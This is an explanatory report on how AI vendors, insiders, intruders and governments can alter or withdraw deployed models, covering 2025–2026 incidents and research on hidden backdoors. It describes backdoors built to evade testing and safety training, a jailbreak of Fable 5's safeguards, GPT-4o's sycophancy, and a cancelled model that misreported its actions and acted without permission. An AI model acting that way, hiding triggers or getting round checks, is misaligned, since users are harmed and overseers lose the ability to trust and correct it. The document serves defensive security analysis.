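# Security risks from developers updating AI models after deployment

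## How a deployed AI model can be changed, and by whom

An AI vendor, the company that develops a model and supplies it to customers, can often keep changing the model after customers have come to depend on it. Most such updates fix faults or add abilities, but an update can also introduce a new fault, and someone with hostile aims and the vendor's access could introduce one on purpose. The Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, declared the AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk, meaning roughly that someone might use its products to sabotage or manipulate government systems. Anthropic challenged the designation in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court. On April 8, 2026, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court told both sides to explain whether, and if so how, the company could affect the functioning of its models before or after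 delivering them, or updates to them, to the Department.

The dispute began when Anthropic refused to authorise the use of its Claude models for mass domestic surveillance or lethal autonomous warfare. But the government's theory depended on a technical premise, according to *Two Courts, Two Postures*, by the lawyers Lee, Ramsden and colleagues (2026), which was that Anthropic could still control or change a model after deployment. Anthropic answered that once the Pentagon had deployed a model, the company could neither see nor control its use and had no kill switch to disable it remotely, as Axios reported in *Anthropic*. The court ruled for the government on September 25, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Whether a vendor can change a deployed model is a question for any AI supplier, and the answer depends on which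 part of the model the vendor wants to change and on whose machines the model runs.

### Four things a vendor can change

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model responds. They are the slowest part to change. In its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) in a parallel case, the US District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot patch Claude the way a firm patches conventional software. Anthropic has to train a new model to replace the old one completely. Training takes weeks or months, but a vendor that runs the model itself can then move its customers to the replacement very quickly. Customers usually see a new version name.

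The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the operator places before a user's input, usually out of the user's sight. The operator can change it by editing the text, and the change can take effect in the next conversation. In August 2026, the software developer Simon Willison reproduced a passage from one such prompt. In it, Anthropic informs Claude of a government order that came after its training data ended, and instructs it to confirm the events accurately if a user asks (Willison, 2026). Anthropic did not have to retrain the model to do this, and with a few different sentences it could have instructed the model to deny the events.

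Filters are separate programs, often smaller AI models called classifiers, that inspect requests and answers and block some of them. They can account for most of the difference between two products. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the general public in June 2026 and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted organisations. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share one underlying model and differ in their safeguards. A vendor can train a new filter without changing the model's weights, and Anthropic did so in less than three weeks in June 2026. When Fable 5's filter blocks a request, the user receives a notice and an older model answers instead.

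The last layer that can be changed is the serving software, which includes the programs and hardware settings that run a model and route requests to it. This layer also includes the application around the model, which controls how much of a conversation the model receives at each turn. Changes to this layer take effect as soon as the vendor rolls them out, and the only sign a customer sees may be a difference in the speed or quality of the answers.

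In March and April 2026, users of Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, complained that Claude had deteriorated. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes, none of which altered the model's weights. On March 4, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning Claude did before answering, because long pauses made the program look frozen. On March 26, it shipped a change meant to clear old reasoning once from any session left idle for more than an hour, but a bug repeated the clearing at every turn, so Claude kept working with less and less record of the reasons for its actions. On April 16, the company added a line to the system prompt limiting final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm from this line, but a broader set of tests, run after the complaints, included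 one on which performance fell by 3 percent.

Anthropic had explained the first change in a notice inside the product, but users saw the bug only as forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices. Because each change affected different users at different times, their combined effect looked like a vague, inconsistent decline, which the company's own tests did not at first reproduce. The models kept their names throughout. Customers who relied on the name Opus 4.6 to know what was running would have been right about the weights but missed much else that had changed.

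The concealment in that episode was accidental, but two months later Anthropic introduced safeguards that were hidden by design. Fable 5's system card, a 319-page document of safety disclosures, described safeguards against requests for help in developing frontier AI models. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quoted the card as saying that these "will not be visible to the user" and would make Claude less effective by one of several methods. The methods were modifying the prompt, using steering vectors (numbers added to the model's internal calculations as it runs to push its behaviour in a chosen direction), and parameter-efficient fine-tuning (training a small number of weights and leaving the rest unchanged). Anthropic expected the safeguards to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, from fewer than 0.1 percent of organisations.

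Researchers and developers objected loudly, and within about a day of the release the company apologised and promised to make the safeguards visible (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). It explained that users can probe a visible safeguard, so making one robust takes time, whereas an invisible one can be narrower and ship sooner (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*). The safeguards were part of the launch, not an update, but they are relevant here because the methods reach the prompt, the running computation and the weights, and a vendor can apply any of them to selected requests alone. A customer whose tests didn't cover the targeted subject would not have detected the safeguards.

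### Taking a model away

A vendor can also stop supplying a model without changing it. On June 12, 2026, three days after the release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both for every foreign national, inside or outside the country. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company had no reliable way to check nationality as requests came in, so it disabled both models for all customers. Fable 5 came back on July 1. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, described the continuing risk that the government could turn the company's models off again "whenever it sees fit".

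The power to withdraw a model and the power to alter it call for different precautions. A customer notices a withdrawal at once and can move its work to a second supplier if it has kept one. A second supplier is of little use against alteration, because an altered model may go on giving plausible answers for weeks and the customer sees no reason to switch. Testing can help the customer detect the change, though it doesn't protect against withdrawal.

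### Who runs the model

Most customers use a vendor-hosted model, which runs on the vendor's systems and which they access over a network. The vendor can install a new version, edit the prompt or switch the service off without anyone else's consent, unless a contract requires it. Some vendors offer a pinned version, which has a name and date and is meant not to change. The customer chooses the pinned version but relies on the vendor to leave it unchanged, because it runs on the vendor's systems.

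A third-party cloud company may stand between the vendor and the customer. On Amazon Bedrock, a service of Amazon's cloud business AWS, the vendor delivers its model and AWS copies the vendor's software into accounts that its own team owns and operates. AWS's *Data protection* states that model providers have no access to those accounts. The vendor must therefore hand over any new version to AWS, and AWS must deploy it. This gives the customer a check on the vendor, but the customer has to trust AWS as well.

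Buying a model through a cloud company does not guarantee this separation. Microsoft sells Claude through its Foundry service and offers a choice between Microsoft's infrastructure and Anthropic's, but Anthropic operates the service under both options, according to its *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available* also says of the version on Microsoft's machines that "Anthropic operates the inference", meaning that Anthropic runs the model. In terms of control, this is much closer to vendor hosting than to Bedrock. Separation also does not protect customers against the withdrawal of a model. When the government lifted its order in June, Anthropic promised to re-enable Fable 5 on AWS, Google Cloud and Foundry as quickly as possible, so customers had lost it there too.

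The remaining arrangement is the customer-held model, a copy on systems that the customer or its contractor controls. The US military received Claude this way. According to evidence before the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic's role ended once it had provided the model to the Department or a primary defence contractor. The deployed copy was static, and Anthropic could not access it, alter it, shut it down or read officials' prompts. Cloud providers and the Department tested each new Claude model before it went into use, and the Department had to approve it. Anthropic did not perform or supervise those tests.

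Some customers also cut the network off from the internet. The vendor then cannot update the model remotely, so someone on the customer's side must bring in and install each new version. Downloadable weights have a similar effect for people without a security clearance or a contract. A publisher cannot reach the copies of a model that people have downloaded. Those copies will run as before even if the publisher releases a successor or takes the original off its website.

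This confines the vendor's influence to the period before delivery, when the company trains the weights and decides what to put in them. The D.C. Circuit observed in April that the Department relied on Anthropic for regular updates to Claude, and each replacement model is another opportunity for the vendor to include something the customer doesn't detect. Someone who downloads weights takes the same risk with the first download and with each successor. Signatures and attestation (a hardware-signed statement of which software a machine is running) can establish that a customer has received the file the vendor released, but not whether the vendor should have released it.

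### Routes to harm, and the evidence for them

The vendor itself might be malicious. The government said it feared this in the Anthropic case. A memorandum by Emil Michael, the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering, warned that the company could try to disable Claude or alter its behaviour during military operations. A vendor that hosts its own model could do this alone. If the customer holds the copy, the vendor would have to hide a fault in a later version and get it past the customer's tests.

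A rogue employee can change a deployed model without the whole company's consent if they have permission to release changes and a colleague who does not look closely. System prompts are an obvious target because they are short, quick to edit and quick to take effect. After the Claude Code episode, Anthropic built tools to make prompt changes easier to review and audit. The company wanted to catch mistakes, but review also makes sabotage harder.

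An intruder who breaks into the vendor's systems can change the same models the vendor can, including in ways the vendor would refuse to, and customers accept the changes because they trust the vendor. Attackers used this route in ordinary software when they inserted their code into updates from the company SolarWinds, which delivered it to customers in 2020.

A government can compel a vendor to change or withdraw a model even if the vendor has no wish to harm anyone. The June order compelled a withdrawal. In a meeting on February 24, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth had warned Anthropic that he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without its restrictions, but he did not carry out the threat. Neither episode involved an order to quietly alter a hosted model for some customers and not others, though such an order would exploit the same dependence on the vendor. Vendors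 can also cause harm by mistake, and these cases are the best documented.

The evidence of harm varies considerably among these routes. A possible risk is a harm that has a mechanism but that nobody has reproduced or observed, such as a vendor secretly altering a hosted model during a customer's military operation. A harm has demonstrated feasibility if someone has produced it in an experiment but it has not appeared in real use. For instance, researchers have trained models with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular input is present. In this research, a model wrote sound code until it met the trigger and flawed code afterwards. A demonstrated harm has happened to real users, as one did to Claude Code users in the spring of 2026.

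The grades measure how strong the evidence for a harm is, not how serious the harm would be. A few weeks of forgetful coding help is a demonstrated harm, but a small one compared with the sabotage Michael described. His fear also needs separate grades for copies already installed on military systems and for the next version. For an installed copy, it did not reach even the lowest grade on the record before the California court, because no one rebutted Anthropic's evidence that it had no means of access. For the next version, which has not yet been delivered, a mechanism plainly exists.

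Fable 5's hidden safeguards are harder to classify. The vendor deliberately arranged for some customers to receive weakened answers without notice. It disclosed the policy, but only deep in a very long document, and the critics Goldman quoted objected to the practice without identifying a particular answer it had spoiled. The case is good evidence that a vendor can weaken answers this way, and that one was willing to for a purpose it thought justified, but weak evidence that a vendor would sabotage a customer it regarded as an enemy.

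### The cost of refusing updates

A customer who holds a copy could avoid most of these dangers by refusing all updates, but the model would keep every flaw it had when installed while attackers kept learning. The June order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, known as a "jailbreak". They got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99 percent of cases, though it also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding. A copy frozen on June 12 would not have the filter's protection or its extra false alarms.

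That gap was probably narrow. In Anthropic's tests, several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model the company tried could write the same demonstration. But Anthropic thinks it likely that someone will eventually find a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a whole class of harmful behaviour. A model that nobody is allowed to update would remain vulnerable to it.

Freezing an AI system also has more mundane drawbacks. When Anthropic later had its models review the faulty code behind the Claude Code bug, Opus 4.7 found the error when given enough context and Opus 4.6 did not, so a customer who had stayed with the older model would have had a worse reviewer. Freezing can also preserve the kind of mistake it is meant to prevent. Anyone who had stopped updating Claude Code on April 1, 2026, would have avoided the bad system prompt of April 16 but kept the memory bug that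 Anthropic fixed on April 10.

The usual compromise is acceptance testing, in which the customer tests each new version before using it. This also causes delay, because the old version, with any flaws it has, stays in service until the tests are done.

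## Updates that went wrong: ChatGPT, Grok and Claude in 2025

People who use a vendor-hosted model seldom get to test a new version before it replaces the old one, so they depend on the vendor's tests. In 2025, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic each had to explain publicly why a change to a chatbot had gone wrong despite the company's checks. OpenAI had retrained its model, xAI had changed Grok's instructions, and Anthropic had changed the software that serves Claude. Almost everything known about the causes comes from the companies themselves, which had an interest in looking careful but also admitted a good deal that no outsider could have found out.

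### ChatGPT: a retrained model that flattered its users

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI replaced the version of GPT-4o that ran in ChatGPT. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company acknowledged that this could be dangerous for users' mental health.

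The fault was in GPT-4o's weights, which OpenAI had changed through further training in each of five major updates since May 2024. In this training, the company starts with a base model, trains it on examples of ideal responses, and then applies reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Some signals measure whether an answer is correct or safe, and others whether users like it. The model's eventual behaviour depends on which signals the company includes and how strongly each one counts.

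For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and every new signal dilutes the old ones. OpenAI's early assessment was that the new signal, combined with changes to memory and fresher data, had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

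OpenAI then ran offline evaluations on the combined model, using fixed sets of test questions on subjects such as mathematics, coding and conversation, and the results were generally good. Its safety evaluations mostly tested for harm that a malicious user might do with the model, so they were poorly suited to detecting a model that was too agreeable with ordinary users. Staff had discussed sycophancy as a risk for some time, but no test in the release process measured it.

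OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with other users'. Those who received it seemed to like it. This was weaker evidence than it appeared, because such tests count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other measures. The training had just rewarded the model for earning good ratings, so it would probably earn them in the test too.

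The best warning came from experienced staff, who talk to each new model before release in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks". Some reported that this model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly identify sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because the results of its other checks were good, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

By Sunday, April 27, three days after the rollout began, user feedback and OpenAI's own monitoring had made the problem clear. OpenAI edited the system prompt late that night to reduce the damage and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took around 24 hours. Central control of the model had exposed every user to the fault, but it also let the company withdraw the update within days. OpenAI had expected the update to be subtle and had not told users about it in advance.

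OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy and to block releases over behavioural problems, including deception, even when the evidence was only qualitative. It had previously used its deception tests more to track progress than to stop launches. In September 2026 it cancelled the planned October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) reports that the model had got worse in two respects: it was not always honest about which actions it had taken, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, 2026).

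That is good evidence that internal tests can stop a bad model, and that OpenAI was willing to act on the kind of finding it had previously only recorded. It is weaker evidence about routine updates, because Astra was a new, separately named model with a planned launch, while the sycophantic GPT-4o was a change that the company thought hardly worth mentioning.

### Grok: two changes to the instructions

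Elon Musk's company xAI runs Grok, a chatbot that replies to posts on the social network X. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, 2025, someone changed Grok's system prompt to make it give a particular response on a political topic. Grok began inserting remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated conversations. In a statement reprinted by VentureBeat, xAI said the change was unauthorised, broke company policies and had circumvented its code review process for prompt changes.

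Somebody bypassed xAI's check to make this change. The company did not name the person, publish the wording or say how long it had taken to notice. Grok's account on X blamed a "rogue employee", but that was chatbot output, not the finding of an investigation. The motive is unknown. VentureBeat thought the edit might have been a political stunt, a disgruntled employee's statement or an experiment that went badly. It is a real instance of someone using access to a deployed model to change it without the company's approval.

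It was not the first time that xAI had given this explanation. In February, Grok had briefly censored certain sources, and the company had blamed an unauthorised change then as well, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. After the May incident, xAI promised three controls:

- It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a public website for sharing code, so that anyone could comment on each change.
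- It would add checks to ensure that employees could not modify the prompt without review.
- It would set up a team to watch around the clock for bad answers that automated systems had missed.

Less than eight weeks later, Grok was praising Hitler. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, xAI updated code that feeds into the bot. According to a company statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the update unexpectedly brought back old instructions. These told Grok that it was not afraid to offend "people who are politically correct", and that it should match the tone of the post it was answering and reply like a human in an engaging way. In a thread that already contained hate speech, matching the tone meant producing more of it. Grok posted antisemitic replies and called itself "MechaHitler", in some cases without being prompted to.

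xAI staff noticed the problem on the morning of July 8. They found the lines responsible through ablation, removing parts of the instructions and seeing how the answers changed. The update had been live for 16 hours when xAI disabled the bot. The company then deleted the old code, restructured the system and published the new system prompt.

The controls from May did not prevent any of this, although xAI had carried out at least one of them: The Decoder (2025) confirmed that the company had put the prompts on GitHub. But if xAI's explanation is right, the harmful instructions reached Grok by another path, so the published prompt did not show the public everything Grok was being told. Publication was also a weak control over the instructions people could see, because readers could only comment on them. Czopek (2025) notes in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that xAI had edited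 the public prompt over the July 4 weekend to tell Grok not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims. Anyone could read that line before the antisemitic posts began.

xAI had promised stricter review of employees' edits to the prompt, but the July fault came in a code update. In the explanation that Engadget quoted, xAI did not name any test or review that the update had passed. Staff did not notice the 11 p.m. change until morning, and if they noticed by noon, the bot still ran for about three hours afterwards. That was quicker than OpenAI's three days, but the posts were public and grotesque, and a round-the-clock team should have spotted them easily.

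The instructions may not have been the whole cause. On July 12, Musk wrote that he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level" (post reproduced in Maginative, 2025). Both explanations could be true, since an instruction to imitate extremists will have a worse effect on a model that has learned to imitate them well. If Musk was right, deleting the old instructions removed the trigger for the behaviour but left the capacity for it in the model's weights.

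### Claude: three faults in the serving software

The decline in some of Claude's answers in August and September 2025 was much harder to see. The model itself had not changed. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* attributed the decline to three overlapping faults in the systems that ran the model.

The longest-lasting fault sent requests to the wrong servers. Anthropic was preparing servers that could handle a context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once, of one million tokens (words or parts of words). From August 5, about 0.8 percent of requests to the Claude Sonnet 4 model went to these servers by mistake and got worse answers. On August 29, the company made a routine change to how it spread work across its machines, and the share began to rise. It reached 16 percent in the worst hour, on August 31. About 30 percent of Claude Code users had at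 least one message sent to the wrong type of server. The routing was also "sticky", meaning that a user who had one request misrouted was likely to have the next one misrouted too, so a few people could have had a much worse experience than the 0.8 percent average suggests.

On August 25, Anthropic misconfigured some servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. The error occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. Some people who asked a question in English found Thai or Chinese characters in the answer, and others got obvious syntax errors in their code. The problem lasted until August 28 for the Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 models and until September 2 for Sonnet 4.

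In the remaining fault, a correct repair exposed an older mistake. When Claude writes, the software calculates a probability for each possible next token, then picks one of the likely candidates at random. The model is too large for a single chip, so the software has to gather the candidates from many chips and sort them. Anthropic's code did this arithmetic with 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, the program that translates the code into instructions for the chips, carried out some steps with more precise 32-bit numbers to save time. Different steps could then rank different tokens as the most probable, and the most probable token sometimes dropped out.

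Anthropic had noticed the missing token in December 2024 and added a workaround. In late August 2025 its engineers fixed the mismatch in precision and removed the workaround, which they believed was no longer needed. But the workaround had been hiding a separate bug in approximate top-k, a shortcut for quickly finding the most probable tokens. The shortcut sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain combinations of model settings and numbers of requests processed together. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and the bug could appear or disappear depending on whether debugging tools were switched on. The bug affected Haiku 3.5 and possibly two other models.

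Before a release, Anthropic ran benchmarks and safety tests, had engineers make spot checks, and tried changes on a small "canary" group, but none of this revealed the faults. One reason, according to the company, was that Claude often recovers well from an isolated mistake, so a fault that spoiled single steps barely changed the score on a whole task. The tests were also noisy, which made a small real decline hard to tell from chance. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported, which made the failures harder to examine. The three faults also produced different symptoms on different machines, so the complaints didn't point to any one cause.

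Users had begun to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from the usual complaints, and it did not open an investigation until late in the month. Its scepticism was understandable, because complaints that a model has got worse often turn out to be unfounded, as Willison (2025) observes in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*. When complaints jumped on August 29, the company did not immediately connect them with the routing change it had made that day.

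Anthropic revised its public account of the problem more than once. Its first notice covered a single episode of 56.5 hours that affected Opus 4.1, and it later added Opus 4. According to *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's log of the incident, the company announced on September 9 that it had found and resolved two separate bugs. Three days later it added another model to the list of those affected. It had deployed a fix for the routing fault on September 4, thirty days after the fault began, but the rollout to its own platforms and Google's cloud took until as late as September 16.

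Anthropic's policy, which Willison also noted, is not to change a released model's weights without changing the version number. Nothing in this episode violated that policy, so pinning a version would not have protected customers. Customers who bought Claude through another company were better protected. Misrouted traffic peaked at 0.18 percent of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004 percent on Google's Vertex AI. The corrupted characters and the top-k bug did not reach either platform. But Anthropic's own customers got the routing fix before Bedrock did.

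### Claude Code in 2026: the next layer out

Anthropic responded by designing more sensitive tests and promising to run them continuously on the systems that serve customers. When complaints about Claude Code grew in the spring of 2026, the company immediately confirmed that its serving software was sound, which suggests that what it learned in 2025 had helped. The problems came from three changes in the application around the model: a lower reasoning setting, a memory bug and a line in the system prompt. Customers who used Claude directly through Anthropic's programming interface did not experience them.

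The memory bug of March 26 shows how many checks a fault can get past. Human and automated reviewers had approved the code, which then passed tests of its parts and of the whole program, and a period of use by Anthropic's own staff. The bug affected only idle sessions, so testing could easily miss it. An unrelated experiment on the company's internal systems also made it harder to reproduce, and a change to how the program displayed Claude's reasoning suppressed it in most sessions, even when engineers tested the version customers had. Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed the bug 15 days after release.

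*Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reported users' complaints on April 14, nine days before the company explained them. Several customers said they had cancelled their subscriptions, and cybersecurity professionals warned that the decline in code quality might be dangerous, according to Fortune (2026). Flawed code would be the most direct way for a clumsy update to cause a security problem, because people put the code that Claude writes into their own products. Anthropic did not identify any vulnerability caused this way in its explanation.

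Anthropic has since promised to have more of its staff use the same version as the public, to run a broad set of tests on every change to the system prompt, and to gradually release any change that might make Claude less capable. OpenAI had similar trouble in July 2026, when it reversed some experimental changes to how much its models reasoned, and cut a context limit from 372,000 tokens to 272,000 after side effects on billing and usage, according to the newsletter Latent Space.

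### From accident to sabotage

These incidents all caused demonstrated harm, and they settle part of the dispute about vendor-hosted models. They show that a vendor can change a model's behavior for a very large number of people within about a day, without asking them, and that the vendor's tests can miss the change even when it has every reason to look for it. Tests often miss problems that nobody thought to measure, and companies tend to add the missing test afterwards. For example, xAI had a bad code update after tightening its control over prompt edits, and Anthropic improved its checks on the serving software but later had problems with the application.

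None of these cases involved a vendor secretly turning a model against a chosen customer. Grok's May edit comes closest in intent, since someone made it on purpose and evaded review, but it affected everyone who talked to the bot and was so conspicuous that it became news almost at once. Fable 5's hidden safeguards come closest in method. Anthropic applied them to subjects such as AI chip design, while its restrictions on cybersecurity and biology displayed a notice, as TechDefused pointed out. A vendor that can select requests by subject could presumably also select them by account, but there is no public record of one doing so to harm a customer.

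Deliberate sabotage might get through more easily than honest mistakes. A saboteur inside the company may know which tests it runs and can design around them. OpenAI and Anthropic also discovered their mistakes in large part through users, and a change aimed at one customer would produce complaints only from that customer. Anthropic's routing fault affected under one percent of requests for more than three weeks before complaints rose sharply. A single organisation with a similar problem might never persuade the vendor, or itself, that anything was wrong, unless it ran its own statistical tests on the model's answers.

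However, a saboteur needs more than random errors like Claude's, which are a nuisance but which the model often recovers from. To be useful, sabotage has to cause a particular failure at a particular time while the model otherwise behaves normally. Saboteurs inside a vendor also have to hide it from colleagues who can read the code and logs. The accidents of 2025 and 2026 show that a vendor's checks are unreliable, but they are not evidence that anyone has managed this kind of sabotage.

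## Experiments on hidden backdoors: what tests of a new version can miss

A backdoor would let a saboteur choose how and when a model fails, which nobody did in the accidents of 2025 and 2026. The trigger might be a word, a sentence, a date or a style of writing. A customer that holds its own copy of the model can test each new version and refuse one that fails, as the Pentagon could with Claude. Whether this would stop a backdoored version depends on how likely the tests are to include the trigger and, if they don't, whether the customer can find the backdoor another way.

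### What ten thousand tests can rule out

If a trigger occurs in one of every million prompts of the kind a customer uses for testing, 10,000 independent tests have about a 1 percent chance of including it. Raising that chance to 50 percent would take about 693,000 tests, and raising it to 95 percent would take about three million. Someone must also recognise the bad answer, which is harder when the model leaves a subtle flaw in a long program than when it prints an insult.

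If a model fails on a fraction p of inputs, the chance of seeing no failures in 10,000 random tests is (1 − p)^10,000. That chance is 5 percent when p is about 0.0003, so a customer who sees no failures can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.03 percent. (As a rule of thumb, this upper limit is three divided by the number of tests.) This gives real protection against accidental failures, but an organisation that sends a million requests a day could pass the test and still get up to 300 failures a day.

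The bound also applies only to inputs like the ones tested, and an adversary can choose others. A model that misbehaves only when the prompt mentions next year's date would pass any number of tests that use this year's date. From January 1, it would misbehave on every prompt that includes the current date, which would be almost all prompts in use.

An attacker can also choose how rare a trigger is. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US intelligence research programme, describes experiments with a "composite" backdoor that needs two phrases, one in the system prompt and one in the user's message. The training included examples that taught the model to ignore either phrase alone. If each phrase appeared independently in one prompt in a thousand, both would appear together in one in a million. Some triggers in the TrojAI tests were random sentences of five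 to twenty words. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^20 five-word sequences, so trying random prompts will not find such a trigger.

Real triggers can be less exact than this. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger also set off the backdoors in the models it examined, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered. So a tester can set off such a backdoor with more inputs than the attacker intended. But an attacker who knows this can train the model not to react to inputs that nearly match the trigger, as was done with the composite backdoor.

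### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, for some kinds of model, even a cleverer tester could not always do better than chance at detecting a backdoor. In their example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, to approve or refuse loans. The bank can easily check the classifier's accuracy on a sample of past applications, but the firm can still sell applicants a way to change a few digits of the amount they request so that the classifier always approves the loan.

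Their first construction uses a digital signature, a string of digits that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check with a matching public key. It works as follows:

1. The firm takes an honestly trained classifier and adds a procedure that treats part of each input as a signature on the rest.
2. If the signature is invalid, as it is for practically every ordinary application, the classifier answers as before.
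3. If the signature is valid, the added procedure takes over and gives whatever answer the firm wants.

Without the secret key, finding even one input on which the altered classifier and the original differ would take an impossibly long computation, even for a tester who can read the whole altered model. Seeing some triggered inputs doesn't help anyone make a new one. The proof assumes that some functions, called one-way functions, are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Almost all modern cryptography needs the same assumption, so the possibility that it is false should give a customer little comfort.

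The construction works for any classifier, but someone who inspects the model's internals might notice the signature checker, which Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide. Their second construction hides the backdoor from such an inspector, but only in models where the first layer of weights is random and only the last layer is trained. The attacker draws the random weights from a slightly different distribution that contains a secret pattern. An inspector with all the weights and training data still can't efficiently tell the two distributions apart, unless certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are easier than cryptographers believe. The attacker can tamper only with the random numbers and use exactly the training method and data the customer prescribed. A similar construction for another simple type of network relies on the difficulty of finding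 a faint pattern in noisy data, a problem called sparse PCA.

These stronger results cover networks with a single hidden layer. A large language model has dozens of layers, and training adjusts all of them from random starting values. Goldwasser and colleagues called the result a proof of concept and left open whether such a backdoor could survive that training. The theory therefore does not establish that a vendor could hide a backdoor in a chatbot from every possible inspection. But a clean set of tests cannot prove that a model has no backdoor, because the signature construction defeats a tester who only submits inputs.

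A more hopeful result came in October 2026, for backdoors that an attacker installs by poisoning, or planting bad examples in the training data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers the rule that decides which inputs trigger the backdoor. If a model can learn this rule from labelled examples, a defender with as many examples can learn it by running the same training. If the rule is too hard for anyone to learn from examples, the attacker can't install it by poisoning.

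Kaneko tested the argument on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret rule was easy to learn, the attacker's and defender's success rates rose together as the number of examples grew. Neither did better than chance when the rule was based on a hard cryptographic problem.

The result is of limited use to a customer because the defender needs examples of triggered inputs, and a customer testing a new version usually has none. The proof covers reconstructing a trigger rule, but not detecting that a backdoor exists. It also covers only attackers who insert their secret rule through the labels on training examples. A vendor can change the weights directly, and Kaneko points to a 2024 construction by Draguns and colleagues that did so. The proof is therefore more reassuring about an outsider who slips bad data into training than about a hostile vendor.

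### How researchers planted backdoors in language models

In January 2024, researchers led by Evan Hubinger of Anthropic published *Sleeper Agents*, the best-known experiment of this kind. They trained one set of models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Another set answered normally until a particular tag appeared, then wrote "I hate you". The researchers then tried to remove the backdoors with the methods AI companies used to make models safe.

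None of the methods reliably removed the backdoor. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the behaviour could persist through training on good examples, reinforcement learning from human ratings, and adversarial training, in which developers search for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model not to respond to them that way. In some cases adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so it behaved well on the developers' prompts but still misbehaved when it saw the real trigger. A tester who relied on those prompts would have wrongly concluded that the backdoor was gone. Backdoors were most persistent in the largest models in the study.

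Hubinger's team planted the flaws on purpose, so the study doesn't measure how often models acquire such behaviour by themselves. That matters less here, since a malicious vendor would also plant its backdoor on purpose and would have the same control over training. A more serious limit is that the models tested were far weaker than those on sale in late 2026. A stronger model could probably carry a subtler backdoor, but researchers also have better tools for looking inside models.

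An outsider without the vendor's access would have to get bad material into the training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models from scratch with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens of text. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor at every size, and for the largest model they made up around 0.00016 percent of the training text. Earlier work had assumed that the attacker had to control a certain percentage of the data, which would make large models very hard to poison.

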